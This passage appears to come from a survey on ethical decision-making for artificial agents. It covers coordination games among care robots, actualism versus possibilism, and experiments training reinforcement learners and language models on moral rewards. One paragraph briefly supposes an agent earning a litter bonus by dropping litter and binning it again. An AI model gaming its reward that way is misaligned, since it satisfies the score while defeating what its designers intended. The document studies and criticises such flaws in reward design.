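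A check at each step could catch the problem if it used a record of earlier stages. The company could record the running ratio, which would be 0.80 after the résumé screening. The skills assessment would then fail the check because it would lower the ratio to 0.64. Stewart's stronger point is that auditors often can't see what a system has stored. They can audit a spam filter one decision at a time if it classifies each email independently. But if a system builds hidden profiles of its users, an auditor who sees only the latest recommendation may be unable to tell what it depended on.

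## How should the agent reckon with choices still to be made, by others and by itself?

Markers and running totals give an agent a record of the past, but the value of an action also depends on future choices, including the agent's own.

Suppose the care home buys a second robot with the same ethical utility as the first. Ada is waiting to get into the bath and Ben is waiting to get into his chair. Each lift takes both robots, and there is time for only one lift. The robots have to set off at the same moment without communicating. Lifting Ada is worth 10 and lifting Ben is worth 6. If the robots go to different rooms, they can't lift anyone.

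| | New robot goes to Ada | New robot goes to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Old robot goes to Ada | 10 | 0 |
| Old robot goes to Ben | 0 | 6 |

If the new robot goes to Ada with probability p, the old robot's expected utility is 10p for going to Ada and 6(1 − p) for going to Ben. Going to Ada is better only if p is greater than 0.375.

Both robots going to Ben is a stable pattern, or *equilibrium*, because neither robot can improve the result by switching alone. Doing so would lower it from 6 to 0. Both going to Ada is stable too. Changing the weights on other people's utilities wouldn't remove the bad equilibrium, because the robots already agree on the value of every outcome.

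Experience can even make things worse. If the new robot has gone to Ada on only 30% of past nights, going to Ada scores 3 and going to Ben scores 4.2, so the old robot goes to Ben. The new robot learns this and goes to Ben too. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, makes the general point that moral agents' options depend partly on what other moral agents believe they ought to do, which an agent overlooks if it only reacts to the world as it finds it.

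### Regan's argument

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan used a game with the same numbers to criticise act utilitarianism. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has chosen the act with the best consequences given what the other did, so both have done what act utilitarianism requires. Yet the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed, which would also have met the theory's requirements. Regan calls the theory *indeterminate* because agents can satisfy it in ways that have results of different value.

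It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two agents will choose the best combination if they know the facts and each knows that the other is rational and well-meaning. Regan replies that this may be common sense, but it doesn't follow from act utilitarianism. The theory in this form judges acts by their actual consequences, so if Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, it requires Whiff not to push either, regardless of what Whiff could reasonably have expected of Poof.

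Another defence is that Whiff and Poof are in symmetrical positions, so the theory should require the same of both, and it is better for both to push than for neither to. Regan answers with a game worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The agents' positions are still symmetrical, but they do best by acting differently, and they satisfy act utilitarianism only if they do. If each pushed with the same probability, the highest expected value would be 3.2, reached when that probability is 80%.

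Giving each agent credit for a share of what the group achieves doesn't help. In one of Regan's examples, a project worth 50 needs at least 60 of 100 people, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. If 59 people have joined, the next person's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83, so he would stay out and the group would lose the whole 50. In another example, the project is worth 110 and 99 people have joined. The last person's share would be 1.1, so he would join, although the project doesn't need him and he could have produced 1 unit alone. An agent should therefore count the difference its act makes, but that same calculation can leave both robots with Ben.

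A rule such as "do your part in the pattern that would be best if everyone followed it" has the opposite weakness. The outcome is worth 10 if both robots follow it. But if the new robot has a fault and always goes to Ben, the old robot will wait beside Ada's bath for help that doesn't come.

Regan wants a theory that works however many agents follow it. He calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no "exclusively act-oriented" theory can be adaptable. Roughly, a theory is exclusively act-oriented if it can be stated in the form "do the act that …". *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, explains that such theories describe an agent's options without mentioning the motive behind them.

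The lifting game shows why such a theory fails. If both robots go to Ben, at least one of them, say the old robot, must have violated an adaptable theory, because together they could have got 10. But the old robot would also have violated it by going to Ada while the new robot went to Ben. The result would have been 0, when the old robot could have got 6 by joining the new one, and the two together could have got 10. So once the new robot has chosen Ben, the old one has no permissible act under the theory.

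### Looking for partners

Regan's remedy, *co-operative utilitarianism*, also requires agents to decide in a particular way. Each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Two robots that both do this will identify each other as partners and go to Ada. If the new robot is faulty and heading to Ben, the old one recognises that it has no partner and goes to Ben too. If both go to Ben out of habit, at least one has failed to follow the procedure, even though neither could have done better by switching alone.

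The procedure can seem circular, because each agent's willingness to co-operate may depend on whether the other is willing. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar decades earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters arguing that it is neither.

For machines, a designer can avoid the circle by having one robot announce "I am going to Ada" without waiting for a reply, and having the new robot follow. The robots don't need to be certain that the message will arrive. If 95% of announcements arrive and the new robot always follows those it receives, going to Ada has an expected utility of at least 9.5.

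Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, objects that the procedure in Regan's theory requires true beliefs about who is willing to co-operate and which plan is best, and some agents can't form them. A small child, for example, might be able to push a button but not understand what a plan is. It seems absurd to say that the child ought to have such beliefs.

Following the procedure can also be harmful in itself. Portmore adapts one of Regan's examples, in which a mad telepath will blow up a department store if an agent uses the procedure. Regan's theory still requires the agent to use it, because his definition of adaptability counts the consequences of the acts that agents choose but not the other consequences of how they choose them.

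A telepath is far-fetched, but Ben could also fall while the robots are still exchanging messages. This is a serious objection to making the co-ordination procedure part of a criterion of rightness. It is less serious for a designer who wants a decision procedure, since she can switch the co-ordination procedure off whenever using it is likely to do more harm than good.

Portmore thinks an agent should treat another's choice as fixed only if the agent can't influence it. In his version of the button game, the letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants to co-operate. Coop will push his button if he sees a C on Uncoop's forehead. Uncoop doesn't want to co-operate, so he has no C and neither of them pushes. By act utilitarian standards, Uncoop does nothing wrong, because pushing would achieve nothing when Coop isn't going to push. Yet Uncoop could have secured the 10 units by coming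 to want to co-operate and pushing his button. Portmore concludes that a moral theory has to assess desires and intentions as well as acts.

That conclusion depends on his assumption that Uncoop can't produce the C by any voluntary act. Robots could have a green light that they switch on when they are ready to lift Ada. Switching on the light and going to Ada would then be a course of action worth 10, and a theory that assesses only acts could recommend it to a robot in Uncoop's position.

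### Choosing without knowing the other's choice

The philosopher John Horty evaluates acts without assigning probabilities to what others will do. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) bases what an agent ought to do on *dominance*, an idea from the study of choice under uncertainty. He developed it into a form of act utilitarianism in a 2001 book. The "states" in this theory are the combinations of choices that the other agents might make at the same moment. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An act is right if no other available act dominates it.

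In the lifting game, the old robot faces two states. Going to Ada is better if the new robot goes to Ada, and going to Ben is better if the new robot goes to Ben. Neither act dominates, so both are permitted. The robots may therefore go to different rooms and lift nobody, although each has acted rightly. Horty points out in *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* that this result isn't even an equilibrium, because either robot could have improved it by switching.

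If we take the new robot's choice as known, only one state remains, and the right act is to go to the same room. On this view, two robots in different rooms have both acted wrongly. Two robots with Ben get only 6, even though both have acted rightly. When every agent acts rightly in this sense, their combination of choices is always an equilibrium, but there may be a better one.

Horty's 2011 theory combines these verdicts by making rightness relative to a point in time. When the old robot sets off, the new robot's choice is still open, so we use dominance. An hour later that choice is settled, and we ask what was best given what the new robot chose. So going to Ada was right when the old robot set off, but wrong in hindsight if the new robot went to Ben.

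This is a sensible way to separate advice from later criticism, but the advice is weak. Even if the old robot is 99% sure that the new one will go to Ada, dominance permits it to go to Ben, because the unlikely state still counts. Expected utility would favour Ada, with 9.9 for going to her and 0.06 for going to Ben. A designer with reasonable estimates of the other agents' behaviour has no reason to ignore those estimates.

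An act can also be wrong by the dominance standard even when it belongs to the best group plan. Suppose Ada needs a tablet. If the old robot takes it to her, the result is worth 1 whatever the new robot does. If the old robot leaves it to the new one, the result is worth 1 if the new robot takes the tablet and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the tablet therefore dominates leaving it. If the old robot leaves it and the new one takes it, the old robot has acted wrongly, even though the pair has achieved the best possible result. Regan holds that whenever a group does the best it can, each member has acted rightly, but Horty shows that this is true only when acts are judged in hindsight.

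### Ranking strategies by their consequences

When agents act more than once, each needs a policy, which game theorists call a *strategy*. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, asks what it means to rank strategies only by their consequences. In his framework, a player has one ranking for each belief about what the others will do. In the lifting game, the old robot ranks going to Ada highest when its belief puts p above 0.375, and going to Ben highest when p is lower.

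Perea distinguishes two requirements:

- Under *preference-based consequentialism*, the comparison between two strategies depends only on how likely each makes the various consequences. If a different belief leads to the same probabilities for both, the comparison must come out the same.
- Under *utility-based consequentialism*, there must also be a utility function that gives each consequence one number and reproduces all the rankings through expected utility.

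Game theorists normally assume the second requirement and treat each complete course of play as a consequence. Perea gives an example that violates it. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave. You would slam the door if you believed she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and close it quietly if you believed she wouldn't have. Each action has the same consequence under both beliefs, yet your ranking of the two actions changes, which violates both requirements.

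You can satisfy them by including in each consequence what Barbara would have done, which is another case of consequentializing. The same question comes up for machines that reward loyalty. Suppose the old robot recharges the new one only if it believes the new one would have helped it in a fire, and there is no fire. If only actual events count as consequences, the old robot's ranking isn't consequentialist. The designer has to decide whether an agent may respond to what others would have done.

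One requirement can also be met without the other when only actual events count. In one of Perea's examples with three players, some of whom can't see all earlier moves, a player's rankings satisfy the first requirement. But judging by her utilities, she is indifferent between outcomes A and B and between B and C, while preferring A to D and D to C. No utility function that gives each outcome a single number can fit this, because A would have to be both equal to C and higher than C. For such a function to exist, the strength of her preference for A over B plus that for B over C must equal the strength of her preference for A over D plus that for D over C.

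Perea proves that the requirements coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone sees all past choices, or if there are only two players and both remember what they did and knew. The proof assumes that expected utility can represent the player's rankings and that no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. A designer who assigns a number to every course of events for three robots with hidden moves therefore assumes more than that only consequences matter. The extra assumption is reasonable, since a robot that didn't satisfy it might have preferences as odd as those in the example.

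### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's own future choices raise a similar problem. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced a well-known example in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the best-qualified person, to review a book. He could accept and write an excellent review on time. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. Suppose his review would be worth 10, the other person's 5, and no review 0.

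*Possibilism* judges an act by the best continuation open to the agent. Accepting could lead to 10, so the professor should accept. *Actualism*, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, judges the act by the continuation that would in fact follow. Accepting would lead to 0, so he should decline.

Each view matches one form of the Bellman equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Possibilism:}\quad Q^*(s,a) &= R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\\
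\text{Actualism:}\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) &= R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))
\end{aligned}$$

Q is the value of taking action a in state s. The first equation assumes that the agent will take the best action a′ in the next state, while the second assumes that it will take π(s′), the action its actual policy π selects. For the professor, accepting has a Q\* of 10 because the best next action is to write, but a Q^π of 0 because his policy is to put it off.

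The two values are equal for an agent that will choose optimally from then on, so a planner that assumes it will do so can use the first equation. They differ if the agent makes mistakes or if someone else will control it later, and also in some learning agents. Of two standard reinforcement learning methods, Q-learning uses the first equation and SARSA uses the second. Suppose a robot in training sometimes takes a random step, so that a short route beside a stairwell carries a 10% risk of a fall. The short route is worth 10 without a fall and −50 with one, and a longer route is worth 8. Q-learning values the short route at 10, as if the robot would take no random steps. SARSA values it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so a robot trained with SARSA takes the longer route.

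### Which continuation should count?

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. If the professor accepts, there will be no review. Portmore, who applies both views to other people's choices as well as one's own, compares this with fleeing a hurricane. One evacuation route is worth 2 if the hurricane takes path 1 and −10 if it takes path 2. The other is worth −10 if it takes path 1 and 1 if it takes path 2. If the hurricane is going to take path 2, it would be foolish to choose the first route just because the weather *could* have been different. Portmore thinks it is equally foolish for Coop to push his button when he knows that Uncoop won't.

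A possibilist can reply that the professor, unlike the hurricane, is deciding what to do. He is able to write the review, yet under actualism his own laziness excuses him, and the lazier he is, the less he is required to do.

Portmore supports this reply with the example of a driver behind a slow truck:

| | Change lanes | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | −10 |
| Don't accelerate | −10 | −5 |

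The driver is so angry that he intends to ram the truck, so if he accelerates he won't change lanes. Actualism requires him not to accelerate, since −5 for not accelerating is better than −10 for accelerating without changing lanes. But his intentions control both his foot and his hands, and he could easily form a better intention. He is still deciding what to do with his hands, so it makes no sense to treat what they will do as a fixed fact.

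Actualism also has a strange logical consequence. It requires the driver to accelerate *and* change lanes, because that is the best combined act, but it forbids the driver to accelerate. Similarly, the professor ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept. Portmore notes that Jackson and Pargetter are content with this result. One possible defense is that the verdicts address different questions, one about the best complete plan and the other about what to tell the editor today, which is what the editor needs to know.

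In Portmore's intermediate position, what the agent should do depends on what the agent can ensure now. The driver can ensure both movements by forming the right intention, so he should make both. The professor should accept the review if he could make a resolution today that would last until he finished it. Otherwise, his future behaviour is as much beyond his present control as another person's, and he should decline.

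This view is the most useful of the three for a machine. A robot that will run the same reliable program all night can rely on its later choices. If a technician is going to change the program at midnight, the robot should forecast what the new program will do. When the forecast is uncertain, the calculation is the same as for another agent. If the professor will deliver with probability r, accepting scores 10r, which is better than declining only if r is above one half.

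An agent can sometimes change what it is predicted to do. If the professor could accept and have a colleague enforce weekly deadlines, and this lowered the utility by 2, he would end up with 8. An actualist could then recommend accepting too. A gap between the results of the two equations is also a useful sign to a designer that the agent has a fault. A robot that turns down a task because it would neglect it does the best it can given that fault, but the designer should still repair it.

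### Responsibility in joint plans

A central planner that controls both care robots doesn't need to forecast what either will do, because it can compare the complete results and send both robots to Ada. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, extends the earlier method of ranking plans by prioritised values to several agents. It covers joint plans like this one, as well as plans that an agent makes alone without knowing what the others will do.

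An agent planning alone could compare plans by their best or worst possible results, but the plans can come out equal on either measure. In one example, a childcare robot shares toys between two children, and its values include giving each child at least one toy and never taking a toy from someone. All the robot's plans have the same worst case, because one child can block everything it does while the other takes toys in the most harmful way. In another example, several agents want someone to empty a bin. The best case is the same whether a given agent empties it or does nothing, since someone else might do it.

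Grandi and colleagues therefore consider whether an agent could be to blame if a value is violated. They distinguish two kinds of blame:

- An agent is *actively* blameworthy if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, although some joint plan would have avoided it.
- An agent is *passively* blameworthy if, for some possible behaviour of the others, the value is violated and a different plan by this agent would have prevented it.

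An agent that leaves the bin is passively blameworthy, since perhaps nobody else will empty it, and it can avoid this blame by emptying the bin. But if ten agents want to avoid blame, all ten may set off for the same bin. The example doesn't account for the wasted trips, and nine of the agents, like the needless volunteers in Regan's example, could have done something more useful.

In the lifting game, suppose that "the robots lift Ada" has a higher priority than "the robots lift Ben". A robot that goes to Ben is actively blameworthy for Ada's missed bath, because the other robot can't lift her alone. A robot that goes to Ada can't be blamed if she misses her bath, because that is due to the other robot. Under this test, both robots are at fault when they both go to Ben out of habit, a shared failure that act utilitarianism misses because neither could have helped Ada by switching alone.

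But the test considers everything the other robot might do, even if its choice is already known. If the new robot is certainly going to Ben, a robot whose first priority is to avoid blame for Ada will still go to her, and they will lift nobody. The test is therefore more useful for working out afterwards what went wrong than for choosing an action when the agent has good information about the others.

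### When altruists do worse than egoists

Agents can even do worse when all are benevolent than when all are selfish. In a *congestion game*, a facility such as a road or a lift becomes slower as more agents use it. Suppose the old robot stands beside lift A and the new robot beside lift B, and both have to go to the laundry. A lift takes 2 minutes if one robot uses it, or 4 minutes for each if both do. Walking to the far lift adds 3 minutes.

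| Choices | Old robot | New robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their near lift | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both use their far lift | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both use lift A | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Both use lift B | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Suppose both robots habitually use the far lift. If the old robot switched to lift A, it would save itself one minute but delay the new robot by two, raising their total time from 10 minutes to 11. An altruistic robot that minimises the total therefore keeps walking to the far lift, and so does the other.

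A selfish robot would switch, because 4 minutes is less than 5. The new robot would then need 7 minutes, so it would switch to lift B, and each would need only 2 minutes. The near lift is faster for a selfish robot whatever the other does, so two selfish robots can't get stuck.

Using the near lifts is stable for altruistic robots too, and it has the lowest total. But altruism also makes a second, worse pattern stable, which selfish robots would abandon. If the extra walk took 4 minutes instead of 3, altruists could be stuck at a total of 12 minutes, three times the minimum, because no robot could lower the total by switching alone. In congestion games where each additional user of a facility adds the same delay, the total in a stable pattern is at most three times the minimum for altruists and at most 2.5 times for selfish agents.

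Hayward argues that altruists who each follow individual reasons often do worse than if they followed "team-reasons", which concern what they should do together. He rejects act utilitarianism in favour of a dualist view, on which both kinds of reason are fundamental. In the lift example, team-reasons favour the near lifts. If both robots act on them, the total falls from 10 to 4, but if only the old robot does, it rises to 11. An agent that recognises both kinds of reason therefore still has to find out, as in Regan's procedure, whether the other robot will move too.

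## How have agents behaved when trained or tested on such models?

An agent can maximise its reward and still behave badly if the reward is a poor account of ethics. For example, each of the altruistic robots that kept walking to the far lift maximised its ethical utility as well as it could alone. A high moral reward in an experiment shows that the training worked, but whether the agent behaved well depends on what its designers chose to score.

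### Early toy problems

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the true ethical utility function as a hidden fact about the world. It uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent doesn't see the state and receives only observations that depend on it. The agent has a reason to ask what is ethical, because the answer can help it get more reward later.

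In Abel and colleagues' Cake or Death problem, the agent starts out thinking that baking and killing are equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking at once has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, killing at once has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and asking first has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The agent asks because asking carries no penalty. If the penalty were more than 0.5, the best policy would be to kill three people without asking. Abel and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent avoids learning what is ethical in ways that carry a large penalty, since it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong. The same feature can make an agent do something horrible because the penalty for checking first is too large.

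In their second problem, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object burns with probability 0.05. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the robot or the object, and asking costs 0.5. Abel and colleagues give these values for the case of a fire (here without discounting):

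| Policy | Owner cares more about the robot | Owner cares more about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 |

They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. But by these figures, asking is best only if the probability that the owner cares more about the object is between about 0.63 and 0.97. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6 and the long route 5.7. The figures for the short route are also inconsistent, because 6.5 is correct only if the object is saved even when the robot burns, and −11 only if it isn't. If a burning robot never delivers the object, 6.5 becomes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5, and the long route is best whatever the owner prefers. Whether the robot should ask therefore depends on a few numbers that the designers chose by hand.

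### Making civility pay

In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) trained agents that affect each other. They define a *sequential moral dilemma* as a stochastic game in which all agents could behave ethically, but at least one equilibrium is unethical. They count an agent's behaviour as ethical if it never violates a given set of norms and earns as much reward as possible for praiseworthy actions.

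In their example, two agents cross a small grid, and a piece of garbage may block the way. An agent can push it aside at once, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a wastebasket. Each agent gets 20 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 for every step before that, and loses 3 if the garbage hits it. With a discount factor of 0.7, the average results for the left and right agent are:

| | Right agent ethical | Right agent unethical |
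|---|---|---|
| Left agent ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left agent unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

Each agent does better by being unethical, whatever the other does. To change this, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues subtract 10 points for throwing garbage at the other agent and add 10 for putting it in the wastebasket. They prove that such changes solve the dilemma if an ethical agent gets more in its worst case than an unethical one gets in its best. Without the changes, the left agent gets 4.37 in its worst ethical case and 6.38 in its best unethical one, so the new rewards have to make up a difference of about 2 points.

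The agents learned by Q-learning for 3,000 simulated days, followed by 1,000 days of testing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues repeated this 300 times for each set of rewards:

| Rewards | Steps to the goal | Days on which an agent was hurt | Days on which garbage ended up in the wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| With the penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| With the penalty and the bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

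The agents clearly learned the rewards, since violence and civility are what the penalty and the bonus target. The experiment provides less evidence about whether civility is good. Two unethical agents score 5.45 each and two ethical ones only 5.30, even though being hit lowers the score. If these points measured welfare, a utilitarian would prefer the violent street. One could reply that 3 points is too little for an injury, that a discount factor of 0.7 penalizes late arrival too heavily, or that clean streets benefit people outside the model. Each reply relies on something the original rewards left out.

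The bonus rewards the act of throwing litter away, so an agent that could drop litter could earn points by dropping some and throwing it away. A reward for a clean street at the end of the day would remove this incentive, but if both agents received it, each could leave the cleaning to the other.

In a later thesis, Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, multiplies the ethical reward by a weight w and calculates how large w has to be. In a simplified version of the garbage example, arriving quickly is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 5. The ethical reward is 1 for using the wastebasket and −1 for throwing the garbage at the other agent. The agent has a reason to use the wastebasket if

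$$5 + w > 10 - w,$$

so w must be above 2.5. If arriving quickly were worth 20, w would have to be above 7.5, although throwing garbage at someone would be no worse than before. The weight measures how tempting the wrong action is, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of how wrong it is.

Rodríguez Soto limits the guarantee to *tabular* learners, which store a separate value for each state and action. Some of these provably find the best policy under suitable conditions. Learners that use neural networks have no such guarantee, so even a correct weight might not make a language model behave as intended.

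### Moral rewards for a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, directly on moral rewards. They had used rewards of this kind in 2023 for simpler learning agents. They chose this model because many agents will have to run on cheap devices.

The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The prompt contained these payoffs and both players' last moves, but called the moves "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from simply recalling what it had read about the game. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

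| Training | Reward for each move |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
| Combined | The model's own points, minus 3 for the same violation |

The model also lost 6 points whenever it gave an answer that wasn't a permitted move. Each training run had 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. In the main experiments, the opponent was either a second model in training or a fixed program that played *tit-for-tat*, copying the other player's last move.

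Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward was the same whether it cooperated with a defector or defected against one. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time, but also avoided defecting against cooperators. Results were similar when two models trained against each other, though models with the utilitarian and combined rewards defected somewhat more.

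The selfish result suggests that the model learned to judge each move separately. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, while one who always defects soon gets only 1. A selfish player who looked ahead would therefore mostly cooperate, even though defection is the selfish choice in a single round. Cumulative evaluation over the repeated game could have made the "selfish" model look cooperative too.

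The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so in a single round the combined reward favours cooperating with a cooperator only if the penalty is above 1.

In a second experiment, Tennant and colleagues gave models the selfish reward for the first 500 episodes and a moral reward for the next 500. The models partly unlearned their selfish strategy during training, and in later tests they played much like models that had received only moral rewards.

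### Selfish partners

A utilitarian reward can make an agent easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating produces 4 points in total (0 for the agent and 4 for the partner), while defecting produces 2 (1 each). A utilitarian agent should therefore cooperate in every round, even though its partner gets all the points. This is correct if a point is worth the same to both players and nothing else matters. But if the partner can learn, cooperating also teaches it to keep defecting, and a reward based on single moves doesn't account for that effect.

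*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of language models in morally charged dilemmas, cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models more vulnerable to selfish agents. The deontological reward offers some protection because it allows the agent to defect against a partner who has just defected. Tennant and colleagues' deontological models mostly defected in that situation when tested.

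### A principle or a habit?

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the models had learned anything general by having them play four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the new labels "action3" and "action4" for the moves. They measured *moral regret*, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the moral reward the model received.

Always cooperating is a good utilitarian strategy in most of these games. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the expected totals per round are:

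| Game | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Defective Coordination is the only game in which a model that has learned to maximise the players' total points needs to behave differently from one that has learned to cooperate. Two defectors get 4 points each, while two cooperators get 1 each. The utilitarian model essentially always cooperated in this game too, and its utilitarian regret was especially high. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma gave it a bias towards cooperation, or that it couldn't take the opponent's previous move into account.

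The deontological models had very little regret by their own standard in all the games. The utilitarian model did about as well by that standard, because an agent that never defects can't violate a rule against defecting. Low regret also doesn't make the rule a good one. In Defective Coordination, the rule forbids "defecting" whenever the other player has just cooperated, even though that is the move that can benefit both players.

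*MoralReason* (2025), which trains models on moral reasoning as well as on final answers, argues that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the moral strategy generalises. Some of Tennant and colleagues' tests support this. When they kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral and the others appeared worse. The selfish model had learned to choose "action2", which now meant cooperating. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with the new labels. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which word or position to choose.

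The models transferred their strategies fairly well to a version of the dilemma that described the payoffs in sentences. They behaved more randomly when the prompt contained no payoffs, for example when the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Even then, the moral models tended to cooperate and the selfish one tended to defect.

These results are also hard to interpret because the prompt for each version of the matrix games asked what the model would do to get the highest possible score in points. To do well on the moral rewards, a model had to learn to disregard the literal question. Asking the model to follow a moral principle might have been easier than training it, but Tennant and colleagues couldn't compare the two because the untrained model rarely produced a permitted answer, with or without moral instructions.

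*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma under a utility function, then trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce them, so the model doesn't have to discover good moves by trial and error. The paper uses two utility functions, one purely selfish and one representing *homo moralis*, a type of person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

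The calculated choices depend on fixed assumptions about how other players behave. Many utility functions can recommend the same moves under one set of assumptions, so it is unclear whether the model learns the utility function or only the choices. A test could change what the model knows about its partner and check whether its moves change as the utility function requires. For example, the care robot deciding which resident to lift should switch from Ben to Ada once the chance that its partner goes to Ada exceeds 0.375.

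### Measuring a model's utilities

A language model may also have something like a utility function that nobody deliberately gave it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked the models to choose between two of these at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

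They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, choosing the numbers that best predicted the answers. For two outcomes x and y, let d be the average utility of x minus that of y, and let v be the sum of their variances. The predicted probability that the model chooses x is then

$$\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{v}\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, d and v are both 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

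This fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models' ratings of lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible results.

These results are good evidence that the answers follow a consistent ranking, but not that the ranking reflects moral values. A model that always chose the more pleasant-sounding sentence would also produce no cycles. When results from the two orders of the options are combined, a model that answers "A" both times gets a preference of 50%, which looks like indifference, although it may only be choosing whichever option comes first.

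Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict the fitted utilities from the larger models' internal activations. This makes it less likely that the ranking is an artefact of the fitted curve. It doesn't show that the model uses the ranking to decide what to do, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect a particular choice.

A more direct test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict what a model will say, although a substantial share of answers named other options. The test also covered only what models said they would do, not how they acted.

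### Which states do the models value?

Each option in the forced choices is a single state, described without who brought it about or how. Someone can prefer that one person dies instead of five and still refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save the five. We therefore can't infer from the measured utilities whether a model would keep a promise or refuse to use harm as a means, unless the descriptions include those facts.

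One of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments did involve sequences, using 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the endings are worth 1 and 0 and nothing else matters, the starting states are worth 0.7 and 0.2. The larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, the pattern disappeared, which suggests that the models' answers took account of how one state leads to another.

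Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of emerging goal-directed planning. But the test assigns rewards only to end states, so it tests whether a model judges outcomes by their final states. A model that gave weight to Ada's painful weeks of physiotherapy, and not only to their result, would fit the test less well, so by the paper's measure it would seem to have less instrumental structure even if it planned just as carefully.

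A further experiment measured how the models discount future money. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various amounts paid up to five years later. Its answers fitted a *hyperbolic* curve much better than the constant discount factor of the Bellman equation. A typical hyperbolic curve gives a reward n months away a weight of 1/(1 + kn). If k is 0.1, $1,500 in ten months is worth $750 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are 50 months further away, the $1,500 is worth about $214 today and the $1,000 about $167, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,500, but it will switch to the $1,000 when that payment comes due.

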